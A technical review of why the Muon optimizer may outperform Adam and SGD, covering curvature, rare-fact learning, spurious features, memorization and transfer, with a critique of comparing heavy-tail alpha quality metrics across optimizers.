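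Shumaylov and colleagues examined step sizes in a simplified regression model. With the best step size at every iteration, gradient descent lowered the loss more than orthogonalized descent. But the best step size for gradient descent fluctuated too much for any practical schedule to follow, while the best one for orthogonalized descent stayed almost constant. In this account, Muon performs better because it works well with a fixed learning rate. This explanation doesn't require any particular weight spectrum, and it is compatible with the flattening view.

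### Curvature along the update

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured curvature directly in a 124-million-parameter language model. Some of them also worked on the 2025 paper about rare associations. They split the effect of a step Z into two parts:

loss decrease ≈ ⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩

The first part is the gain that the gradient G predicts, and the second is a penalty from the curvature, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Muon and Adam were compared at equal validation loss.

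Both optimizers had similar predicted gains and step lengths, but Adam's penalty was larger. Directional sharpness is ⟨Z, H[Z]⟩ divided by the squared Frobenius norm of Z, which gives the curvature per unit of squared step length. Adam's was 1.76 times Muon's on average.

A small example shows how a flat step can have lower directional sharpness than a gradient step. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the curvature is 100 along the strong direction and 1 along the others. The directional sharpness is (9 × 100 + 3)/12, or about 75, for a gradient step and (100 + 3)/4, or about 26, for a flat step. With the best step size for each, the loss falls by 0.08 under gradient descent and by 0.17 under Muon. If all four curvatures were equal, gradient descent would do better. Muon's gain in this example depends on the strong gradient direction also being the sharply curved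 one.

*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* finds this alignment in a trained model. For one step, 87% of the gradient's squared norm lay in directions with positive curvature, and most of that lay in the top third of those directions by curvature. The curvatures varied by a factor of more than a million. Wu and colleagues' finding that the strongest direction tolerates the smallest step is consistent with this.

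The team computed the loss change on the batch that had just contributed to the update. Wu and colleagues found that this makes weak directions look too tolerant, so the measured gap may be somewhat too large.

Curvature is also linked to rare associations. The team trained a 9-million-parameter model on artificial text whose word frequencies they could make more or less uneven. Adam's directional sharpness was 1.63 times Muon's with no added unevenness and 1.9 times Muon's at the highest level (2.38 against 1.25, both relative to Muon's starting value). Uneven data therefore increases Muon's advantage but does not account for all of it. The team calls the curvature explanation complementary to the one based on rare associations.

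### Training with a fixed weight spectrum

Changing the update's spectrum usually changes the weight spectrum too. Pion, an optimizer by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pion*, avoids this by never changing the singular values of the weights. Each step rotates the weight matrix from both sides:

W → RWP

Pion computes R and P from the gradient and the current weights. Because both matrices are orthogonal, only the singular directions change, and the singular values stay at their random starting values apart from small approximation errors. Pion's isospectral share, as Goyal and Ramkumar use the term, is always 1.

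Shi and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 54 billion tokens. Pion reached a validation loss of 2.7350 and Muon 2.7225, both substantially lower than AdamW's. Pion averaged 47.7 on eight benchmarks and Muon 46.3. More than half of that difference came from one reading-comprehension test, BoolQ, so the benchmark ranking is less certain than the near-tie in loss.

Another experiment used a small 60-million-parameter model with all the normalization layers removed. AdamW and Muon soon failed with numerical overflow, while Pion trained to the end. A fixed spectral norm limits how much each layer can amplify its input, which normalization layers usually control.

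Pion shows that a language model can learn well without its weight spectrum becoming flatter than it was at random initialization. Learning also does not need outlying singular values, since a Pion-trained matrix cannot develop any. But the spectrum may still matter, because Pion preserves the high effective rank of its Gaussian starting weights. If AdamW's weights lost rank in this experiment as they did in Goyal and Ramkumar's, then Muon and Pion, the two optimizers with lower loss, were also the two that kept a broad spectrum. A sharper test would start Pion from weights with a few dominant singular values and check whether it still matched Muon.

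### The case for weak directions

The best defense of the flattening view comes from Goyal and Ramkumar's own data. Wang and colleagues' 2025 theory attributes Muon's advantage to the weak components of the gradient, which carry rare associations. Goyal and Ramkumar found that a model can learn from those components once the optimizer enlarges them, and that the components account for nearly all of Muon's gain in the language model. They also reproduced the higher weight rank under Muon and write that rich learning depends on the small singular values taking part.

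In this view, flat weights are a sign that the weak components have grown, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call the cause. The results with random and inverted updates also fit this view, because those updates take large steps in weak directions. Truncated SGD does not enlarge the weak directions relative to one another, and it performs worse.

Pion fits the simple version of the theory less well, because in that version a matrix learns an association by increasing the corresponding singular value, and Pion never increases any singular value. The matrix must instead store associations by turning its existing singular directions towards them. A one-to-one match between singular values and facts therefore can't be a general account of learning, though it might still describe a Muon-trained matrix.

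Goyal and Ramkumar's experiment also leaves open what the weak directions contain. They recorded the average validation loss, which does not separate rare facts from common text. The result of their 3.309 run could come from better recall of rare facts, smaller improvements spread over all text, or both.

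## Whether flatter weights hold more rare features

Most of Muon's gain in Goyal and Ramkumar's language model came from weak directions, which could hold rare facts, minor cues that happen to predict the answer, redundant copies of a rule, or noise. If they hold real knowledge, anyone who examines only the largest singular values will miss more of it in a Muon-trained model than in an Adam-trained one.

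Wang and colleagues think flatter weights hold more rare facts. They argue that models trained with Muon learn rare items sooner than models trained with Adam, still perform better on them when training ends, and store them in singular directions of their own. Each claim needs separate evidence, because Adam could start late and catch up, and a model trained with Muon could learn more rare facts without storing each one in its own direction.

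### Imbalanced data before Muon

The idea that rare items explain differences between optimizers is older than Muon. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues argued that Adam outperforms gradient descent on language models because of heavy-tailed class imbalance. The classes are the possible next words, a few of which are very common while most are rare. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to how often each class appears, so it learns the rare ones slowly.

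Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to Muon in a study of imbalanced data, using shallow vision transformers and a theory based on linear regression. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, they found that orthogonalized updates learn the principal components of the data more evenly, which improves both training and generalization.

### Rare facts about invented people

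Wang and colleagues tested language models on facts whose frequency they could control. They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace, and turned them into six questions per person, such as "Which company did Ashton Hilda Older work for?". The main text puts the data set at over 200,000 people, but the construction in the appendix yields 32,768, so the larger figure may describe the collection they drew on.

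The most common person appears in 196,608 training questions, and the second most common appears in half as many. The rest fall into groups, each with twice as many people as the one before, and each person in a group appears half as often as those in the previous one. The last group contains 16,384 people with six questions each. They are half of all the people but appear in only about 6% of the questions, so a model can reach a low average loss while knowing almost nothing about them.

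Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT model to answer the questions and recorded how often the first token of its answer was right. The table gives this accuracy for three of the rarer groups. The last two columns show mixed runs, in which Muon trained only the named matrices and Adam trained the rest.

| Questions per person | Step | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum | Muon on value, output and feed-forward | Muon on query and key |
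|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85% | 31% | 16% | 81% | 47% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 31% | 99% | 97% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 39% | 15% | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96% | 30% | 15% | 93% | 35% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 29% | 100% | 94% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14% | 9% | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32% | 11% | 8% | 25% | 12% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 98% | 26% | 13% | 95% | 29% |

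Accuracies of 8% or 9% are probably close to guessing. Every birth date starts with one of twelve months, so a model can get some first tokens right without having learned anything about the person.

Muon learns rare facts sooner than Adam. On people with 24 questions, Muon scored 96% after 5,000 steps, while Adam scored 30%. In the mixed runs, most of Muon's advantage came from the matrices thought to store facts, which fits the theory. The pattern also held in a model with gated feed-forward blocks, where Muon scored 99% on the rarest people at step 10,000 and Adam scored 24%.

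Whether Muon also learns more facts in the end is less certain. Adam was still improving on the rarest people at the last checkpoint with published numbers, rising from 11% to 26% over the previous 5,000 steps. On the 24-question group, Adam went from a similar level (30%) at step 5,000 to 89% by step 10,000, so the rarest group may follow the same path later. On the 96-question group, Adam has already caught up, and both optimizers score 100%.

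The appendix describes a search for good learning rates for the web-text models but not for this task. A poorly chosen learning rate could make Adam look slower than it is, though the rate would have to be far off to explain a gap this large. The questions test recall of the training data, so the result shows how quickly a model memorizes, not how well it generalizes.

### What the one-layer theorems assume and prove

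Wang and colleagues back up the experiment with a model small enough to solve. It has K facts. A vector eₖ encodes the subject and relation of fact k, a vector oₖ encodes its object, and a single matrix W connects them. The model's probability for object j, given the question about fact k, is

P(j | k) = exp(oⱼᵀWeₖ) / Σᵢ exp(oᵢᵀWeₖ)

If fact k makes up a share pₖ of the data, the loss is −Σₖ pₖ log P(k | k).

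The theorems assume that the e vectors are orthonormal, as are the o vectors. The facts fall into two frequency groups, and all facts in a group are equally common. W starts at zero, and every step uses the gradient over all the data. None of the optimizers has momentum, and Adam is simplified to sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

To measure balance, Wang and colleagues take one step large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of at least 1 − ε, and then look at the worst-learned fact. Let r be the frequency of a rare fact divided by that of a common one. As K grows, they prove the following:

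- Under gradient descent, the worst probability is at most of order ε^(−r) K^(r−1), which goes to zero.
- Under Muon, it is at least 1 − ε(1 + O(log K / K)), so the worst fact is almost level with the best.
- Under sign descent, it depends on the embeddings. With some it equals 1 − ε, and with others it is at most of order ε^(−0.7) K^(−0.3).

For Muon the result also holds over many steps.

A case with 100 facts shows the mechanism. Suppose 20 common facts make up 80% of the data, so each has a share of 4%, and 80 rare facts share the remaining 20%, at 0.25% each. At the start every object has a probability of 1%. Fact k contributes

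pₖ(oₖ − ō)eₖᵀ

to the step, where ō is the average of all the object vectors. A gradient step therefore moves a common fact 16 times as far as a rare one. If the step is large enough to bring the common facts to 90%, the correct object's score leads every other by 6.79. A rare fact gets a lead of only 6.79/16 = 0.42, and its probability becomes e^0.42 / (e^0.42 + 99), or about 1.5%.

The gradient matrix has 19 singular values of 0.04, one of about 0.036, 79 of 0.0025 and one of zero. Muon sets the 99 non-zero values to 1, and the leads of common and rare facts then differ by only about 1%.

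| One step that brings common facts to 90% | Common fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 90% | 1.5% |
| Muon | 90% | 89.6% |
| Sign descent, each fact on its own input and output neuron | 90% | 90% |

The balance depends on there being many facts. With only two, the model just has to decide between two objects, and the gradient is

½(o₁ − o₂)(p₁e₁ − p₂e₂)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so Muon only rescales its single nonzero singular value. A fact that is 100 times as common still gets an update 100 times as large.

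The theorem about sign descent proves that Adam can learn facts unevenly, but not that it neglects rare ones. Its unfavourable embeddings come from an example that groups the facts in threes, and a common fact and a rare fact in the same position within their groups get the same treatment. The numbers in the proof also imply that the sign-descent step gives the facts in one of the three positions a slightly higher score for a wrong object (1.013) than for the right one (1.007), so no single step of any size can teach them. The evidence that Adam neglects rare facts comes from the biography task.

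The theorems also describe a moment early in training, when the model has just learned its best fact. Wang and colleagues simulated 999 facts over many steps and tracked the gap between the best and worst probabilities. Under all three optimizers, the gap rose and then fell as the loss went down, because once the common facts are learned, their gradients fade and the rare ones catch up. So in this model, Muon only learns rare facts faster. This advantage lasts only if training stops before the other optimizers catch up, which may well be normal for large language models.

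The theory also simplifies in Muon's favour by assuming that every training step includes every fact, whereas a real batch contains only some of the rare ones. Muon can strengthen a rare fact only while the momentum still includes some of its gradient, and the theorems give no estimate of how much this matters.

### Weak features that are not rare

Orthogonalization scales all directions in the gradient to the same size, whatever they represent. A direction may be weak because it represents either a rare fact or a faint cue that appears in every example. Dragutinović and colleagues studied the second possibility, using spurious features, which are predictive in the training data but fail elsewhere.

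They lit up one extra pixel in each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so a classifier could use either the shape or the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs with the best learning rate they found for each optimizer. Then they tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel for the wrong digit, such as a handwritten 3 with the pixel for 2.

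The network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer. Its accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to its accuracy on normal images until the former had peaked. With Muon, a gap appeared before that peak, so the network was already using the pixel when it was best at recognizing shapes. On images with conflicting cues, the final SGD model followed the shape more often and the final Muon model followed the pixel more often.

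To connect this with the theory of singular values, Dragutinović and colleagues gave each feature a strength that grows like a mode in a linear network. They converted the two strengths into shares, so fully grown strengths of 3 and 1 would mean reliance of 75% and 25%. The predicted curves resembled the measured ones for both optimizers, but only qualitatively. In the linear theory's two-mode network, gradient descent and Muon ended with identical strengths, whereas here they left the network with different preferences after training on the same images.

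The ranking reversed when the pixel was brighter. With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, because the shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. With a bright pixel, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The faint-pixel result contradicts earlier claims, including one that Dragutinović and colleagues attribute to Vasudeva and colleagues, that SGD's preference for simple solutions makes it depend more on spurious features than Muon does. Which optimizer does better depends on whether the useful or the spurious feature is stronger.

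The comparison uses peak accuracy on clean images, which can only be found with a set of clean images. Someone who doesn't know that the training data contain a spurious cue would not know when to stop training. The pixel is also present in every training image, so the experiment does not test rare features. It does suggest that the extra directions in a Muon-trained matrix may hold cues nobody would want the model to use.

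### Shared rules and separate copies

Dragutinović and colleagues ran another two experiments to test whether the additional directions duplicate knowledge. In the simpler one, a linear network maps the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed output vectors. It has seven input sources, each with its own code for the four numbers, and seven output channels, all connected through one shared 64-by-64 matrix. It is trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. It can learn these as separate cases or translate every source into a common code, which would make the other 35 work as well.

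SGD found the common code and gave the right output for all 49 combinations, while idealized Muon, without momentum, learned only the 14 in the training set. Both reached essentially zero training error. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4 under SGD, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank under Muon.

The explanation uses the same mechanism as the theory of rare facts, but with the opposite outcome. Under gradient descent, a hidden unit that serves many combinations receives a larger gradient than one that serves a single combination, so the shared solution grows fastest. Muon's orthogonalization removes this advantage from a rule that applies everywhere, just as it does from common facts.

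Dragutinović and colleagues call the higher rank a clear sign of memorization, which is plausible, but rank alone cannot distinguish memorized cases from noise. Each batch contained one example of each allowed combination, so an update had up to 14 directions of equal size, and some may have reflected the random choice of examples. Deleting the weaker directions and checking whether the 14 trained combinations still worked would separate the two explanations.

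The other experiment trains a two-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. Starting from 1, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The training data had skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The SGD model handled −2 nearly as well as 2, while the Muon model did badly on it. The SGD model's solution was close to low-rank and relied mostly on one head, whereas the Muon model used both heads more equally. Changing the order of the training data did not help the Muon model, but controlling the order in which it learned its weights did.

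These tasks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues designed them so that a shared rule exists but is only partly visible in the training data. Their main results also compare Muon with SGD, which nobody knows how to use reliably for large language models, so the practical choice there is between Muon and Adam. They cite a study by Yuxing Liu, Jianyu Wang and Tong Zhang (2026) in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD. More memorization would also help with questions about invented people, so the benefit that Wang and colleagues report and the harm that Dragutinović and colleagues report may come from the same behaviour.

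### Robustness, transfer and the rank of hidden states

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper on rare facts, provides evidence from ordinary training. The team trained a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

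They then tested the models on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and on text with typing errors. On the text, Muon had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than Adam, at 37.9 against 39.7 in the smaller GPT-2 model and 31.9 against 33.6 in the larger one. On the images, Muon had the highest average accuracy with both networks, although its lead over SGD was small with the convolutional network (32.2% against 31.9%). For each optimizer, they also trained simple classifiers for new tasks on the frozen hidden states, and Muon did best in all eight combinations of network and task.

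These tests compare models after equal training, not at equal performance on clean data. A model with a lower loss on clean text should also do better on text with typing errors, so part of the improvement may come from the model being better overall.

The team links the transfer results to the higher rank of the hidden states under Muon. The connection seems loose, judging by the figures for the vision transformer.

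| Vision transformer | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of hidden states (squared values) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| Transfer to car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Transfer to food categories | 71.6% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Transfer to flower species | 84.6% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Transfer to satellite images | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

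SGD's hidden states had nearly twice the effective rank of Adam's, yet SGD did worse on corrupted images and clearly worse on two of the four new tasks. In the language models, too, performance did not track effective rank. Effective rank was 44% higher under Muon than under Adam in the smaller GPT-2 model but only 5% higher in the larger one (29.7 against 28.3), while Muon's gain over Adam on damaged text was about 5% in both. The larger model had only one run per optimizer, so this is suggestive at best.

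The theory in the same paper explains how Muon could give more weight to fine distinctions. It assumes that classes are grouped into blocks, such as a "dog" block containing the breeds. Each block has n classes, and each input contains a block feature of strength a and a class feature of strength b. The ratio of between-block to within-block strength in the trained model's outputs is √(1 + a²n/b²) under Muon and 1 + an/b under sign descent. With a = b and n = 100, the ratios are about 10 and 101. If there are also 100 blocks, the effective rank of the outputs is about 1,960 under Muon and about 110 under sign descent, out of a maximum of 9,999.

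In this example, perfectly flat updates still leave the coarse distinction ten times as strong as the fine one, because the inputs are uneven. The comparison holds at equal loss, which makes it stronger than the comparisons of real networks. But every class is equally common in this theory, so it applies to fine features but not to rare ones. The measurements on ImageNet and web text do not separate rare classes or words from common ones either.

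The transfer results are consistent with those of Dragutinović and colleagues. Learning more small visual details can help a network tell car models apart. The circle task required the network to find one rule and reuse it, and the extra features did not help there.

### Whether rare items get their own directions

None of these experiments tests whether a rare fact occupies its own singular direction in a trained transformer. The one-layer theory assumes something close to this, representing the facts as orthogonal vectors in a space with as many dimensions as facts. Even there, the SVD does not recover individual facts after a Muon step, because the 99 equal singular values in the worked case allow many different sets of singular vectors.

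In the biography experiment, no single matrix could have a separate singular direction for each of the 32,768 people, because it would need more than a billion entries and the whole model has 160 million parameters. The model trained with Muon still answered 98% of the questions about the rarest people correctly, so it must have stored these facts in combinations of directions, in several matrices, or both.

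Muon could still spread rare facts over more directions than Adam does, including weak ones that Adam barely uses. The accuracy figures don't show whether it does, because Wang and colleagues measured weight spectra in models trained on web text and recall in models trained on biographies. One could test this by removing a biography model's singular components in order of size and recording which people it forgets. If it forgot the rare people when the small singular values were removed, the flat spectrum would be holding rare knowledge. If it forgot common and rare people together, the size of a singular value would have little to do with how often a fact appeared in training.

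## Whether heavy-tail quality metrics can be compared across optimizers

The heavy-tail exponent alpha is a quality metric computed from a trained model's weights alone, and a low alpha is considered good. Muon tends to produce a flatter weight spectrum than Adam, which should raise alpha. A Muon-trained model could therefore score worse than an Adam-trained one even if it predicts text better.

### How WeightWatcher fits alpha

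Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed the theory behind the score, heavy-tailed self-regularization. According to the theory, a network that learns well builds strong correlations into its weights, which give the squared singular values a heavy tail. KDnuggets' *Power Laws in Deep Learning* (2018) shows an early example, the last layer of the image classifier AlexNet. The layer's squared singular values do not fit the Marchenko-Pastur curve of a random matrix, and their tail extends past 40.

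WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that implements the theory, treats one weight matrix at a time. It picks a lower cutoff λₘᵢₙ for the squared singular values λ (the eigenvalues of WᵀW) and fits the power law to the n eigenvalues above it. The standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₘᵢₙ)

If the tail reaches far above the cutoff, the logarithms are large and α is small.

The theory does not fix the cutoff. The usual method, from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), tries each eigenvalue as the cutoff, fits α each time and keeps the cutoff that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The tail can therefore contain a tenth of the eigenvalues in one matrix and most of them in another.

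According to WeightWatcher's documentation, the best layers of the best networks have an alpha close to 2. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's firm, claim that generalization improves as alpha falls, but only down to 2. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) reports that users of the score treat values between 2 and 6 as good, values below 2 as a sign of memorization, and values above 6 as a sign of too little training.

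Martin and Christopher Hinrichs derive the score from statistical mechanics in *SETOL* (2025). They model a single layer as a student that learns from a teacher, and they measure the teacher's properties from the trained network. The tail is a measured input, so the derivation does not predict which tail a given optimizer will produce. They also cover a second score, AlphaHat, which multiplies alpha by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

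Alpha does not depend on the overall size of a matrix, because doubling every weight multiplies all the eigenvalues by four and leaves their ratios unchanged. AlphaHat does depend on size, so doubling the first matrix of a two-layer ReLU network and halving the second changes both layers' AlphaHat without changing the output. With base-10 logarithms, doubling the weights of a layer with an alpha of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 raises its AlphaHat from 6 to 7.8. Optimizers differ in how large they let weights grow, so AlphaHat is even harder to compare across them than alpha.

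### The original evidence came from within model families

Martin and Mahoney's claim that the scores track quality without test data applies to comparisons within a group of related models, as Wilson and colleagues note. In LightOn's account of a talk by Martin, the scores likewise predict test accuracy only within one architecture series. Its best-known example compares two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2. GPT had unusually large alphas in some layers, which the account attributes to its dirtier training data.

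Models in one series usually share a training recipe, including the optimizer. If alpha ranks these models correctly, that is little evidence about whether an alpha of 3 indicates the same quality under Adam as under Muon.

Wilson and colleagues compute their own score from the final layer, and a lower score should mean a better model. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across many image models, −0.66 across six Pythia language models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a random ordering gives a correlation at least as strong as these, in either direction, roughly 10–18% of the time. Neither their score nor the older heavy-tail scores worked for vision transformers.

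Their formula also conflicts with a simple reading of alpha. It gives the best score to a matrix whose singular values are all equal, but the power-law fit gives that matrix the worst possible alpha. When the formula's one free parameter is set to its best value, the score depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values to their geometric mean, which is lowest when the values are equal. For singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squares have an arithmetic mean of 3 and a geometric mean of 1.73, so the penalty is ½ ln(3/1.73) = 0.27, compared with zero for equal singular values.

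Wilson and colleagues nevertheless present their theory as support for heavy tails. Their model of the spectrum has two shape parameters, κ and β, and raising κ alone does make the tail heavier. They prove that once the ratio κ/β has reached its best value, raising κ further improves the score. But β must then rise too, to keep the ratio at that value. The arithmetic mean stays fixed while the geometric mean goes up, so the spectrum becomes more even by this measure.

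### The alpha of a flat spectrum

Suppose the squared singular values fall with rank as λₖ = C/kˢ. The number of values above a level λ is then (C/λ)^(1/s). Differentiating gives a density proportional to λ^(−1−1/s), so

α = 1 + 1/s

Alpha is larger when the values fall more slowly. The table also gives the ratio of the largest singular value to the hundredth largest, which is 100^(s/2).

| Decay exponent s | Alpha | Largest singular value ÷ hundredth | Usual reading |
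|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 | memorization |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | best |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | good |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.6 | edge of the good range |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.3 | too little training |
| 0 (flat) | no finite value | 1 | none |

A flat spectrum makes every logarithm in the estimate zero, so the formula divides by zero.

Adding the same amount to every singular value can by itself move a matrix across the whole range. For example, if 100 singular values fall from 10 to 1 as 10/√k, their squares fall as 1/k, and the estimated alpha is 2.0 from all 100 values and 2.3 from the ten largest. If idealized Muon steps then push every direction the same way and add 10 to each value, the singular values run from 20 to 11, and alpha is 8.1 from all 100 values but 5.0 from the ten largest. The matrix has kept everything it had before, but it now counts as undertrained when all 100 values are used and as good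 when only the ten largest are.

A flatter spectrum can therefore score as poor quality whatever the test loss. This is inferred from the formula, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how flat the spectra of Muon-trained weights are. In language models trained with Muon, the spectra stay well short of flat.

### Where heavy tails come from

How alpha should respond to a change of optimizer depends on what produces the tail, for which researchers have three explanations. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) contrasts two of them, gradient noise and a few large steps.

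In the first account, the randomness of small batches produces the tail. If each step multiplies a quantity by a random factor that is usually below one but sometimes above it, occasional runs of large factors produce very large values, which give the distribution a power-law tail. This requires noise that grows with the quantity it disturbs. A Muon step has the same spectral norm however large the weights are, so its noise should not grow in this way, which suggests thinner tails and a higher alpha under Muon. *From Muon to Spectra* conjectures the same for large, roughly square matrices trained with Muon instead of SGD, excluding output layers. Its derivation mishandles the noise, so the conjecture rests on the general argument.

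The second account of heavy tails does not require noise. Kothapalli and colleagues (2024, 2025) trained small networks to imitate a known target, using the full data set at every step. A few large steps of gradient descent or Adam pushed one singular value out of the bulk, and a heavy tail developed later. A full-rank Muon step spreads its movement over all directions, so Muon should be less likely to produce a single spike first, and the tail should appear later or not at all. This is again an inference, since the experiments did not include Muon.

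Under this account, differences in when the tail forms complicate any comparison. According to *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times*, a run whose tail first appears at step 5 and one whose tail appears at step 190 can end with similar exponents. Two optimizers could also show different alphas at a checkpoint only because one of them has not yet formed its tail.

In the third account, the tail reflects structure in the data. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) studies SGD on data generated by a known target function. The target's influence accumulates over many steps and lifts a few outliers above a Marchenko-Pastur bulk. Outliers alone are not a power law, but *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* found five leading outliers together with a heavy-tailed bulk in the trained weights when the target depended on five directions. In a related experiment,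 the directions of the 100 largest singular values aligned with those of the target.

If the data shape the tail, the optimizer should matter mainly before the network has fitted the data. Under Muon, alpha would start high while all directions grow together, then drop as the weak directions reach their targets and the strong ones keep growing. Large language models rarely train long enough to fit their data, so a Muon model might keep a higher alpha than an Adam model even if the data shape the tail.

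### Alpha measured under Adam and Muon

Few studies report alpha for the same network under different optimizers, and nobody appears to have published values for Shampoo. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Muon learned faster at first, but the two had similar accuracy after 20 epochs.

| Layer | Alpha under AdamW | Alpha under Muon |
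|---|---|---|
| First | below 2 | about 4 |
| Second | close to 2 | about 4 |
| Third | close to 2 | close to 2 |

In the first two layers, alpha was about twice as high under Muon as under AdamW, at similar accuracy. This is expected if flat updates raise alpha, though the Muon values stayed inside the good range. By the usual reading, the AdamW network is the one with a problem, because its first layer looks overfitted. Over 500 epochs, Muon's alpha values moved slowly towards 2. This fits the account based on data structure, but the other two accounts do not rule out such a drift.

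For the first layer, the study used WeightWatcher's standard fit for AdamW but an option that clips the largest eigenvalues for Muon. Dropping the largest values from a tail raises alpha, so some of the difference between the optimizers may come from the fitting method. The second-layer comparison does not have this problem, but one small network on an easy task is not enough to establish how alpha behaves in language models.

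For language models, the main evidence comes from *HTMuon* by Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama models of 60 and 135 million parameters on web text with Muon and with COSMOS, a hybrid optimizer that they class as a variant of Muon. Muon gave a higher average alpha across layers and a higher perplexity than COSMOS. They conclude that flattening the update thins the tail of the weights and limits how good the model can get.

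### HTMuon

Pang and colleagues built an optimizer, HTMuon, based on this conclusion. It raises each singular value of the momentum to a power p (0.125 by default) instead of setting it to one. Qi and colleagues studied the same family of updates. With the default p, a direction 100 times weaker than the strongest gets a step 0.56 times as large as the strongest direction's.

They prove a version of the formula for alpha above for singular values instead of their squares. If the momentum's singular values fall as 1/k, the SGD step has an alpha of 1.5, the HTMuon step has an alpha of 1 + 1/(2 × 0.125) = 5, and the Muon step has no alpha. These alphas describe the update's spectrum. Pang and colleagues measured alpha for the weights separately and found it lower under HTMuon than under Muon in most layers of their Llama and image models.

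The perplexity results come from two groups. One of them developed Soren, a rival optimizer, and reran HTMuon on the same model sizes in *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026). The table gives perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Muon, Pang and colleagues | HTMuon, Pang and colleagues | Muon, Soren paper | HTMuon, Soren paper |
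|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 28.80 | 27.88 | 36.86 | 35.32 |
| 135 million | 22.23 | 21.25 | 27.42 | 26.15 |
| 350 million | 16.81 | 16.79 | 21.73 | 22.58 |
| 1 billion | 14.33 | 14.17 | 18.41 | 18.44 |

Both groups found gains of 3–5% on the two small models. At 350 million parameters, one study found no gain and the other found a loss of 4%, and at 1 billion the differences were about 1% or less. In Pang and colleagues' largest run, HTMuon replaced Muon only every fifth step, to save computation. The Soren paper's baselines are all much worse than Pang and colleagues', so the two training setups must differ. Soren's developers also had a reason to prefer their own method. Even so, the gains on small models do not establish that heavier tails help at scale.

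Soren's results fit poorly with the heavy-tail explanation. Soren passes each singular value through a sigmoid, which maps positive numbers to between ½ and 1, so in its exact form the strongest direction never gets more than twice the step of the weakest. Such an update cannot have a heavy tail, yet Soren tied with HTMuon at 135 million parameters and did better at the other three sizes.

Pang and colleagues tried another variant that replaces each singular value of the momentum with a fixed negative power of its rank, regardless of its size. This variant gave the weights a lower alpha than Muon did, and it outperformed Muon but not HTMuon. A heavy-tailed update was therefore enough for some gain. But the update changes both what the model learns at each step and the final tail, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

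HTMuon's weights also had smaller spectral and Frobenius norms than Muon's. If they moved less from their random starting values, that may explain part of the difference in alpha.

A lower alpha did not always go with a better model in this family of optimizers either. Pang and colleagues searched over p and found that 0.125 worked well, so making the updates more uneven helped only up to a point. Dong and Sawin's p = ⅓ did worse than Muon in pretraining, while the weights it produced lost effective rank faster. On the 60-million-parameter model, AdamW had a perplexity of 31.85 and Muon 28.80. If AdamW's weights there had a heavier tail than Muon's, as they did on handwritten digits, then alpha would rank the two optimizers in the wrong order. Pang and colleagues compared alphas only among Muon and its variants, so it is unknown whether this happened.

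### Networks that work with a bad alpha

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that alpha does not track quality even under one training recipe. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts.

They then reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, this lowered accuracy by less than two points, but alpha often moved far outside the good range. Redrawing a layer with new random values lowered accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, yet some of the redrawn layers still had an alpha of around 5.

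One can defend alpha against the first result by arguing that a high alpha correctly describes a layer still in its untrained starting state, and that the network did not need that layer to be trained. The second result is harder to explain, because random numbers that ruin the network have a good alpha.

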